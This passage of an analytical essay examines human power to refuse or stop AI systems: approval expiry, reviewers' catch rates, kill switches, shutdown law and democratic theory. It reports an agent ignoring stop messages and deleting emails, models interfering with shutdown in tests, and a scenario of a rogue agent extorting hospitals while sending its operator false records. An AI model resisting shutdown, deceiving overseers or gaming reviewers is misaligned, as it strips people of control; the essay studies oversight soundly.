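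It also gives the council more chances to end a good project. Suppose that at each renewal the council ends 5% of good projects and half of harmful ones, and that its mistakes are independent from one renewal to the next.

| Length of each approval | Good projects left after 30 years | Average time before the council ends a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 2 years |
| 5 years | 74% | 10 years |
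| 10 years | 86% | 20 years |
| No expiry | 100% | No limit |

Short terms suit projects that could do great damage, but for a bridge they would waste a lot and prevent little harm. The losses should be smaller than in the table if a project's record helps the council recognise a good one. If the council wrongly refused 1% of good projects at each yearly renewal, 74% would remain after 30 years. But a council that reads the same reports every year may also miss the same danger every year, so harmful projects could last longer.

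Expiry does nothing about a catastrophe that strikes before the first renewal, or about a self-spreading bacterium that is already in the soil.

Legislatures have long passed laws that expire, with mixed results. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which let the government demand business records, was renewed several times before it lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on an extension. Expiry eventually ended a power that Congress might never have voted to repeal, but it took more than 18 years. A council with 1,000 approvals that each last five years would have to consider 200 renewals a year on top of new proposals, and tired members might approve most of them with little scrutiny.

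The result of refusing to renew an AI system's permission must also be tolerable. If the system runs the water supply, someone else must be able to keep the water running when its permission expires. Each approval should therefore require a working alternative for as long as the approval lasts, which makes the service more expensive but keeps refusal possible.

Expiry dates may be most valuable on permissions to remove human approval. If the council lets a bank drop human approval of its loans for two years, human approval returns in the third year unless the council decides otherwise. For the human veto to stay suspended, the council would have to give in to competitive pressure again at every renewal. The bank would have to keep paying enough trained loan officers to take the work back, even though they would do very little of it during those two years.

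## Whether the people who can refuse notice the danger and can act in time

Caps and expiry dates are useful only if people can recognise a dangerous project and stop it. Suppose the soil-cleaning bacterium comes before the council, or an AI agent is already doing something harmful. Somebody has to notice the danger, decide to act and have the authority to do so, and the stop has to take effect before the harm becomes permanent. The council's catch rate d, the chance that it stops a harmful proposal, is the product of the chances of getting through each of these four stages. If each stage works 80% of the time, the council stops only 41% of harmful proposals.

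One weak stage keeps d, the overall chance of stopping the danger, low even if the other stages are strong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people notice the danger, a 90% chance that they then decide to act, and a 90% chance that they have the authority to do so, but only a 20% chance that a stop takes effect. Then d is about 15%. Perfect detection would raise d to only 16%, while doubling the chance that a stop takes effect would double d. A project that needs the council's permission to start is easy to stop, because nothing happens until the council agrees. Halting one that is already running is much harder.

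### Noticing a machine's mistakes

People often miss the errors of a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight. All the students could see the same instruments, but some also had a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who had it missed about 41% of the problems because they had come to rely on its warnings. Students without it missed about 3%.

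Experience helps people notice errors, though not enough. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

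The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system discriminated in some cases and was programmed to be fair in others. The professionals were equally likely to follow its advice either way. Discrimination is hard to see in one decision, since it may show up only across many applicants. But interviews suggested that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have noticed the discrimination and not objected.

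In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require an agency to show that its overseers can do the job before it relies on them. For the council, this would mean measuring how often it catches harmful proposals in tests, before the AI system starts making real ones.

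People can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them. The council might therefore approve too much while the AI system has a clean record and refuse too much after its first accident.

### Why rare dangers are the hardest to catch

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the patients had cancer, but 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

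Boredom may be part of the reason, but even a reviewer who never got bored could miss more dangers as they became rarer. Imagine that each proposal gives the council an impression of how dangerous it is, which can be written as a score. Harmless proposals score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The council refuses anything above some threshold. If it wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the threshold should be

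1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p),

where p is the share of proposals that are harmful. The rarer the danger, the more alarming a proposal must look before refusing it is probably right.

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Harmful proposals the council stops | Good proposals it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

The volunteers and radiologists missed far fewer rare targets than this formula implies, so real people do not follow it closely. But it explains why someone can be right about almost every proposal and still provide very little protection.

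The council should minimise the total loss from its mistakes rather than their number, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful and would lose 1,000 times as much as a good one gains, the best threshold is again about 1. The council then stops 84% of harmful proposals and refuses 16% of good ones. For every thousand proposals, this gains about 683 times the benefit of one good project compared with letting everything through, while the threshold that minimises the number of mistakes gains only about 7 times that benefit. Both thresholds pass the earlier test, because their refusals avert more harm than the benefits they block, even though the second stops hardly any harmful proposals.

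The more cautious threshold would be hard to maintain. The council would refuse about 159 good projects for each harmful one it faced, and supporters of those projects would call it paranoid. If the council considered 200 proposals a year, a member serving five years would have a 37% chance of never seeing a harmful one.

Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An outside body could likewise slip flawed projects in among the council's real ones and tell the members afterwards which they were. This would give the members practice and yield an estimate of d. If they caught 40 out of 50, d would be about 80% for dangers of that kind. The planted projects would have to be fairly rare, because a test with half the proposals harmful would make the council look more reliable than it is. The outside body also can't plant a danger that nobody has thought of, so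 the council might pass every test and still approve the bacterium.

### Approving an agent's requests

People who use AI agents already review large numbers of proposals. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. The company was concerned that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many.

We can't tell from the 93% approval rate how well these users catch harmful requests. If 1% of the requests were harmful, users who refused 7% of all requests could have caught every harmful one, or only about 7% of them if they refused at random. To measure d, somebody has to check which requests were actually harmful.

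Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from refusing actions in advance to stopping the agent while it worked. This is often reasonable for software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be a bad way to oversee anything irreversible.

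### Deciding in time

People sometimes fail to stop an obvious danger even when anyone present may do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes passengers walked past him, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside him. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

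Summer Yue, who worked at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, had the opposite problem in February 2026, when she tried to stop an AI agent from her phone and could not. By her own account, she had asked the agent, called OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway. She sent it several messages telling it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer it was running on. Yue thought her inbox was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation to make room, and lost her instruction to wait.

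Yue noticed the mistake at once and had every right to stop the agent, so only the last stage failed. Her messages went to the same agent that was ignoring her earlier instruction. The computer gave her a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Perez recommends that kind of separation for any stop, so that the agent cannot decide whether a valid command applies to it or disable whatever enforces the command.

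How much a delay matters depends on how the harm grows. An agent that deletes one email a second will delete 1,800 in half an hour, and twice as many in an hour. Harm that spreads from computer to computer can grow much faster. If it doubles every ten minutes, half an hour multiplies it by 8 and two hours by about 4,000. An irreversible catastrophe has to be stopped before the point of no return, and acting even a minute after that may not help.

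Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was working towards automatic shutdowns. Its staff now have thirty minutes to check a severe alert. Automatic shutdowns would save up to that half hour, but only after an alert. OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it, so in that case faster detection would have saved far more time than faster decisions.

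### How often somebody stops a harmful AI system

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He had two AI models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. He settled their disagreements with rules he had mostly fixed beforehand, and decided some of the harder cases himself. After he removed incidents where AI played only a minor part, 1,213 were left.

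In 972 of the cases Perez examined, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the necessary technology or given anybody the authority to use it. Perez found no case in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle.

A rough estimate from these figures is that somebody had the means and the authority to stop the system in about 48% of the incidents, and did so in about 41% of those. If somebody had been able to stop the system in every incident, and had done so at the same rate, the share of systems stopped would have risen from 20% to about 41%.

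The council's own catch rate could be much higher than 20%, because the database collects things that went wrong and is much less likely to include a danger that somebody stopped in time. Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The two AI models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in five.

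Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies decided on 76, government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Cloud providers and online platforms cut off another 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

Where nobody could stop the system, legal authority was lacking in 506 cases and technology in 126. That split depends partly on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content as a legal gap, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads. For AI agents and other autonomous systems, technology was lacking in 30 of 35 cases. But most of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents, so the database is weak evidence about the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

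### Where a shutdown can act

An order to stop an AI agent has to reach something that somebody controls. The agent's program may run on one company's computers while the model that does its thinking runs on another's. Perez identifies six places where a stop could act:

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | How the stop can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Other software may still carry out instructions the model has already given |
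| The agent's connections to tools and services | The organisation using the agent | The agent may find another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program keeps running |
| The computer chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Export rules limit who can buy chips, not how buyers use them |
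| The power supply | An electricity company or data centre | Records of what happened may be lost |

Stopping the agent at any of these places does not undo the emails it has already sent, the payments it has made or its changes to other people's records. In controlled tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

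Each place also allows narrower and broader stops. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to cut off that person's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge could require several broad stops at once, which would disrupt many uninvolved people. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the agent is running, which effective stop would be least disruptive, who can carry it out, and how to check that it has worked.

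Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI fast enough. They describe a company that builds an agent for cyber operations on a model licensed from a developer and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and extorts payments from them. It also sends the company false records, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot switch the agent off because it doesn't control the company's version of the model.

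If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court, which takes time. They would also have to find the building where the agent is running. Running a model needs far less computing power than training one, so it could be in many more places. Cutting the building off from the grid might not work either, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. The paper also assumes that the agent cannot quickly move to other computers. If it can, cutting the power would probably achieve little.

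Colgan and colleagues treat cutting off the electricity as the last of six measures, after monitoring, revoking the agent's passwords and network access, shutting down the model, shutting down the building and forcing network companies to disconnect it. If each measure independently had a 50% chance of failing, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. But Colgan and colleagues expect a capable and hostile system to try to make several fail together, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. The chance of all six failing could then be much closer to 50%. This is the problem of correlated mistakes again, except that the proposer may be causing the correlation.

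### Who may order a stop

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Of these, only the laws of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam apply to the AI system itself while it is running. The other four cover stopping a service or some use of the system. The table compares those three laws with two American bills.

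| Law or bill | What can trigger a stop | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer's judgement, or reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or rights | The organisation using the system | High-risk duties postponed until December 2027 at the earliest |
| South Korea's informatization law | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | In force |
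| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident | The developer or provider, or a government agency when necessary | In force since March |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A defined incident, such as ten deaths from unintended AI conduct | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| California's SB 1047 | Conditions the developer sets in advance | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |

Under the EU's rules, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a way to stop it, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people to oversee it. No public authority can stop the system directly. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, but that takes longer. The organisation using the system loses money by stopping it, and it depends on the provider's instructions to know what is dangerous. The provider must report a serious incident within two to fifteen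 days, depending on the kind of harm.

California and New York require AI developers to report some dangers within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The report can go to any suitable authority, such as the police, but neither law gives that authority the power to halt the AI system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, block a particular kind of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with one Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats.

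The Secretary could give an order only after a covered incident. This is reasonable for harms that begin small and get worse, but it would not help against a catastrophe that comes without a smaller incident first. A lower threshold would protect people earlier but cause more false alarms.

Feldgoise and colleagues list several other recent American proposals, including a Senate bill, a second House bill and Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch in California. In early October, Perez still found no American AI law that would let anyone halt a running system. Britain has not created such a power either, and Perez lists it among the countries that had no binding AI statute as of July.

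### When the stop itself does harm

A power to shut down AI systems could itself cause a disaster. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, makes this objection to Lieu's bill. A switch meant for emergencies can also turn off a system when nothing is wrong. If hospitals and the power grid rely on that system, an attacker who takes control of the switch could do enormous damage without breaking into either. An official who wrongly believes there is an emergency could do the same damage.

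Whether the switch is still worth having depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the AI system would cause a catastrophe, which the switch would prevent half of the time, and a 1% chance that somebody uses the switch wrongly. The switch then lowers expected loss only if the catastrophe would be more than 20 times as bad as a wrongful shutdown. An irreversible catastrophe would easily be that much worse, unless a wrongful shutdown could also do lasting damage to civilization. For smaller dangers, the switch could well do more harm than good.

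Engineers have ways to make a shutdown less harmful. In a chemical plant, stopping everything at once can cause the leak that operators are trying to prevent, so they shut down equipment in a fixed order. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A system that runs hospitals in ten regions could have a separate switch for each, so that an attacker who gained control of one switch would affect patients in only one region. But if the danger were in all ten regions, somebody would have to use all ten switches in time.

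A government could also deliberately misuse the power by shutting down a company that had criticised it, or by threatening to do so unless the company changed what its AI system said about politics. By making such a threat, the government would be using a power to block as a power to direct, as the Roman tribunes did.

It can be hard to tell whether a stop is justified. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It trained a new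 safeguard, and both models were available worldwide again by 1 July.

The government used an export-control rule because it had no law designed for stopping AI systems. This weakens the argument that refusing to create a shutdown power would deny governments one, since they may improvise with laws that have fewer protections. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

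Perez proposes that each emergency order should specify the activity to be stopped and include the reasons and the conditions for restarting the system. The order should expire after a short time unless officials show again that it is necessary, and the companies affected should be able to challenge it quickly. The companies that carry it out should be able to check that it is genuine, so that attackers can't issue fake ones. These limits would make abuse harder to hide and easier to reverse, but a government that controlled the courts could still ignore them.

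Another safeguard would be to require two officials to agree. Suppose each would order a justified stop 80% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time, and they judge independently. Requiring both reduces unjustified stops from 10% to 1%, but also reduces justified ones from 80% to 64%. If either could act alone, they would make 96% of the justified stops, but also 19% of the unjustified ones. A law could let either official order a stop for a few hours and require both to extend it. Most unjustified stops would then end within hours, though even that could be too long for a hospital without a backup.

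## Whether protection or self-government explains the value of refusing

Since people miss dangers and are slow to stop machines, it might be safer to let another machine do the refusing. Whether the council should agree to that depends on why it wanted the power to refuse. Political theorists have long had a similar disagreement about elections. Some think voting matters because it lets people get rid of bad rulers, and others because it lets people rule themselves.

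### The vote as a veto

Karl Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, complained that theorists since Plato had asked who should rule, when the useful question was how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thought elections were the best method anyone had found, though he didn't claim that majorities are usually right. He based his case on the evil of dictatorship because he was certain of it, whereas he doubted the goodness of democracy. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he divided states into only two kinds, according to whether their citizens can remove the government without bloodshed.

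In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the economist Friedrich Hayek called democracy a "sanitary precaution" against the abuse of power. He expected any government that people cannot remove to fall into bad hands sooner or later. But he did not think democracy was the highest political value, and he thought an unlimited democracy could be worse than a limited government of another kind.

William Riker, an American political scientist, supported a similar view with mathematics in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He used "populism" for the belief that governments should do what the people want, and argued that there is often nothing that the people as a whole want. Suppose the island could have ferries, a bridge or a tunnel, and that a third of its residents belong to each of these groups:

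| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bridge | Ferries | Tunnel |
| B | Ferries | Tunnel | Bridge |
| C | Tunnel | Bridge | Ferries |

Two-thirds of the residents prefer the bridge to the ferries, two-thirds prefer the ferries to the tunnel, and two-thirds prefer the tunnel to the bridge. Whichever option the island gets, most residents would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can avoid such problems without breaking some other seemingly reasonable condition.

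Riker concluded that voters cannot use an election to tell a government what to do and can only remove the people in charge. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* (2021), a sympathetic review of his book, quotes his description of voting as "a wholly negative kind of control". In Riker's view, democracy gives people an occasional and unreliable "popular veto".

This is the protection account applied to rulers. Its great advantage is that people with no common goal can still agree on what to avoid, so a power to block catastrophes needs much less agreement than a power to choose a future. The island's residents can't agree on one of the three crossings, but nearly all of them would prefer any of the three to ruined soils. The council can also refuse before an irreversible catastrophe happens, while Riker's voters usually remove a bad ruler only after he has done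 some harm, which would be too late.

### Whether a popular veto is enough

The political scientist Gerry Mackie thinks Riker's account of democracy leaves out too much. In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2003), he objects that in Riker's account, voters remove officials more or less at random. He adds that Riker cannot explain why removing officials is good without appealing to the kind of public interest Riker himself has rejected.

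In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie recalls asking an acquaintance who knew China well about its student democracy movement. The acquaintance replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. Riker would have disagreed, because he wanted people to be able to remove their rulers. But anyone who values voting only as protection must be willing to give it up if something else would protect people better.

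In *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006), Keith Dowding replies to Mackie that elections as Riker describes them don't have to remove officials at random. They protect people as long as bad officials are more likely to lose office than good ones. If voters remove 60% of corrupt officials and 40% of honest ones, taking a bribe raises an official's chance of losing office by 20 percentage points, so she has a reason to turn down any bribe worth less than a fifth of what another term is worth to her. The off-switch game likewise requires refusals to be correlated with harm.

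Dowding's reply still requires some standard for telling bad officials from good ones. That standard is easy to set for catastrophes, because hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be bad. It is harder to set for decisions about bridges and budgets, so protection explains the veto best when a decision could cause a catastrophe.

There is also a practical argument for relying on protection. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg warns that people who defend democracy by insisting on its intrinsic value help its critics by suggesting that only blind faith in the people's will could support it. Someone happy to let the AI system decide everything is unlikely to change her mind on hearing that refusal is valuable in itself, but she might if she learned that refusal had stopped something terrible.

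Sean Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, finds a different fault in Riker's theory. If democracy requires only that voters can remove officials, a country would count as a democracy even if officials who lost an election had to leave only when a hundred dice all came up six. A stricter definition that excluded this case would still not be enough. Ingham imagines a country in which anyone may run for office, but only members of one social class do, and they all want the same unpopular policies. Voters there can remove any official, but they will always get another who wants the same policies. People who could only replace one AI system with another trained in the same way would be in the same position.

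A veto over policies doesn't have this problem. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can block any proposal, whether or not a will of the people exists. Riker distrusted referendums and citizens' juries, but Ingham argues that Riker's mathematics counts in their favour.

However, a proposer can sometimes get a result that a majority opposes by choosing the order of its proposals. Suppose the island's residents vote on each proposal themselves, and the AI system is trying to get a tunnel approved. If it proposes the tunnel first, groups A and B will refuse, because they prefer the ferries. If it proposes the bridge first, A and C will accept. Once the bridge has replaced the ferries as the reversion, B and C will accept the tunnel. A majority has approved each step, but two-thirds of the residents like the tunnel less than the ferries they started with. Group A could prevent this by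 refusing the bridge, its own favourite, but only if its members foresaw the tunnel proposal.

Mackie thinks such cycles are rare in practice. Ingham sees no good evidence for that, particularly when a decision has several parts, such as how to divide a budget among three services. Cycles should be less of a problem when a proposal could be catastrophic, since almost everyone would rank the catastrophe last.

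### Authors and editors

Philip Pettit's *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. As authors, they elect representatives who look for good policies, which makes the government less likely to overlook a policy it should adopt. As editors, they challenge policies that serve only a faction, which makes the government less likely to adopt a policy it should not.

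The council can block proposals but cannot make them. By Pettit's standard, a country in which people could only block decisions would have half a democracy at best, and a country with elections but no way to challenge decisions would also have only half. In a 2024 lecture, *Democracy*, Pettit again objects to treating democracy as a matter of elections alone.

Pettit's wider theory explains why an editor is useful even when no disaster threatens. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, and he calls this domination. A slave with a kind master has an easier life than one with a cruel master, but still depends on the master staying kind. If the AI system always made excellent choices for the island and nobody could challenge them, he would say that it dominated the residents.

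But Pettit's editors cannot refuse a decision just because they dislike it. They must argue from reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, and an impartial judge decides whether they are right. The council might therefore lose a case against the bridge, unless it could show that the bridge served one group at the expense of the rest. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit answers the objection that dispersing power causes gridlock by creating too many veto points. A right to challenge a decision should cause less gridlock than a right to refuse it outright, because a judge can dismiss the challenge.

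Rousseau gave refusal a larger part in self-government by holding that no law was valid until the assembled citizens had ratified it in person. His tribunate could also block anything, but its job was to protect the constitution, not to govern. He wanted its members to have no share in making or carrying out the laws, and to meet only at intervals so that they didn't become tyrants.

Rousseau did not, however, expect the people to write their own laws. He thought this required a lawgiver of extraordinary intelligence, who would draft the laws but have no authority to enact them. James Harrington had made a similar proposal in *Oceana* (1656), in which a small senate proposes laws and a popular assembly accepts or rejects them. Both writers thought a people could govern itself while someone cleverer proposed its laws, as long as the people made the final decision. This is probably the best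 historical support for the council on the self-government account.

Rousseau's lawgiver leaves when the work is done, though. His example was Lycurgus, who by tradition gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws. The AI system would stay and keep making proposals, and it would know far more than the council about what else it could have proposed.

### How expected refusals change proposals

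Harrington explained his two assemblies with the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first has a reason to cut it evenly. The council is in a weaker position than the second girl, because it can only accept the piece on offer or send the whole cake back.

Economists study this weaker position with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first tested in 1982. One person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If people cared only about money, the second person would accept any offer above zero. In most experiments, proposers offer around 40%, and people often refuse offers below about 20%. Evidently, many people will give up money rather than accept an unfair division, and proposers expect this.

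A proposer who doesn't know what the holder will accept also has a reason to ask for less. Suppose the AI system wants a large share of the budget for its computing centres and will get 2% if the council refuses. It thinks the most the council will accept is either 12% or 18%, with equal chances. If it asks for 12%, it gets 12%. If it asks for 18%, it gets an average of 10%. It should therefore ask for 12%, even if the council would have accepted 18%. It should ask for 18% only if it thinks there is less than a 37.5% chance that the council's limit is 12%. A council that would accept 18% can therefore gain by refusing it once, because the system may conclude that the limit is lower and ask for less.

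Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) found this kind of bargaining between American presidents and Congress. Presidents vetoed fewer than 3% of the bills they received in the decades after the Second World War. They vetoed far more of the most important bills when the other party controlled Congress, and Congress often sent back a revised version. President Bill Clinton, for example, vetoed two bills to overhaul welfare before signing a third in August 1996. He got more money for child care, but the law was still largely what Congress wanted.

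A veto holder's influence can grow over time. In *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021), Salvatore Nunnari analyses a committee that repeatedly divides a fixed sum. One member has a veto, and each agreed division becomes the default for the next round. In theory, the veto holder ends up with almost everything, because the others cannot reverse its gains without its consent and it can play them off against each other. This takes longer if the veto holder has fewer chances to propose a division. Nunnari's laboratory experiments supported the main predictions.

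The council would have less influence than Nunnari's veto holder if it faced a single AI system, because it would have no rivals to play off against each other. It might have much more if several systems competed for its approval.

Pettit calls this effect "inhibitory" control, because authors censor themselves when they expect an editor to object. So the power to block and the power to direct are less distinct in practice than Montesquieu made them. Still, unless the council openly bargains, it can influence the AI system only on actions the system would otherwise try to take.

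The threat of refusal also gives the AI system a reason to make proposals that the council will accept, which may not be the safest ones. If the members dislike ugly dams and cannot recognise weak ones, the system has a reason to propose handsome dams. This influence therefore protects the valley only to the extent that the council can notice danger. Self-government requires less of the members, because they can know what they want their valley to look like without understanding engineering.

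Switzerland has had a popular veto of this kind since 1874. Citizens who collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days can force a national vote on a new federal law. Most laws never face such a vote, partly because the government consults parties, cantons and interest groups beforehand to find out who might object. (Swiss citizens can also propose constitutional amendments, so they have directive power too.)

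### If a machine were the better guard

Suppose engineers build an automated guard that stops 99% of harmful proposals and never blocks a good one. The protection account seems to imply that the council should hand over its veto. A defender can reply that the council may still catch something the guard misses. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, and the council stops half of the harmful ones that get past the guard but also 5% of the good ones, its veto is worth keeping when the average harm is more than about 10,000 times the average benefit. So the council should give up its veto over bridges and power stations but keep it over proposals that could end civilization. This reasoning assumes the council doesn't rely on the guard's own reports.

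Popper's question also applies to the guard, since people need a way to remove it if it turns out to be bad. If replacing the guard counts as a proposal, the guard could block its own replacement. The protection account therefore gives people a reason to keep at least the power to dismiss the guard.

On the self-government account, people lose something by handing over their veto even if the guard never makes a mistake, because they no longer decide for themselves. But people can govern themselves and still appoint a fire brigade, provided they can change its orders or disband it. Defenders of the account could therefore accept a guard that stops catastrophes, while leaving decisions about the bridge to the council.

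### If the proposer were known to be harmless

Suppose everyone knows for certain that the AI system will never propose anything that does more harm than good. Refusing a proposal would then prevent no loss, so the protection account implies that the council should disband.

A defender might say that nobody could be certain of this, and that a system that is harmless today might change after an update. These are good reasons to keep a real council, but they change the example instead of addressing it. Anyone who still thinks the residents would lose something if the council disbanded must value refusal for more than protection. Even Popper seems to have done so, since he wrote that a dictator, "even if he were benevolent", would rob everyone else of their responsibility.

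This case is also a problem for the self-government account. The harmless system could offer better ferries, a bridge or a tunnel. All three would do more good than harm, and the choice between them would shape life on the island for generations. The system makes that choice when it decides what to propose. The council can only accept the proposed crossing or go without, which is a poor way to decide what kind of place to live in. If refusal is valuable because it helps people govern themselves, self-government also gives them a reason to want directive power.

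One might also doubt that a harmless system would make anyone less free. Few people feel less free because of a good bus timetable they never voted on. Pettit could reply that they can complain about the timetable and vote out the city government if it ignores them. If they could do neither, they would depend on the timetable staying good.

### If the council could refuse only catastrophes

Suppose instead that the council may refuse only projects that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. On the protection account, this limit might lose very little. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the council would keep 250 of the 310 it gains by refusing, provided it was no worse at recognising the catastrophic one. It might even do better, because it would have fewer projects to read.

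This works only if someone other than the AI system decides which projects are potentially catastrophic, since the system could describe the bacterium as routine farming. The council would need the right to examine any project and to refuse small risks that add up to a catastrophic one.

On the self-government account, the restriction removes most of the point of having a council. A defender of this account could still accept it as a minimum, because preventing a people's extinction protects every later act of self-government.

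The protection account needs the idea of self-government in a similar way. If AI systems took permanent control but kept everyone healthy, rich and entertained, Anthropic and many others would still count this as a catastrophe. Since people would be as comfortable as before, the harm would have to be largely the permanent loss of their power to run their own affairs. Someone who thinks self-government has no value in itself could object that the AI systems might later treat people badly, which is a serious risk, but she could not call the takeover a catastrophe while they still treated people well.

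### If the council refuses a good project it dislikes

On the protection account, refusing the safe bridge is a mistake, but there is a reason to tolerate more such mistakes than Hamilton had in mind. If the council could refuse only when it won the argument, an AI system that argued better than the members could talk them into something dangerous. If they can refuse without giving a reason, they will block a few safe bridges, but they can also stop a project that seems wrong to them even if they cannot explain why. This helps only if they have unexplained doubts about harmful projects more often than about good ones.

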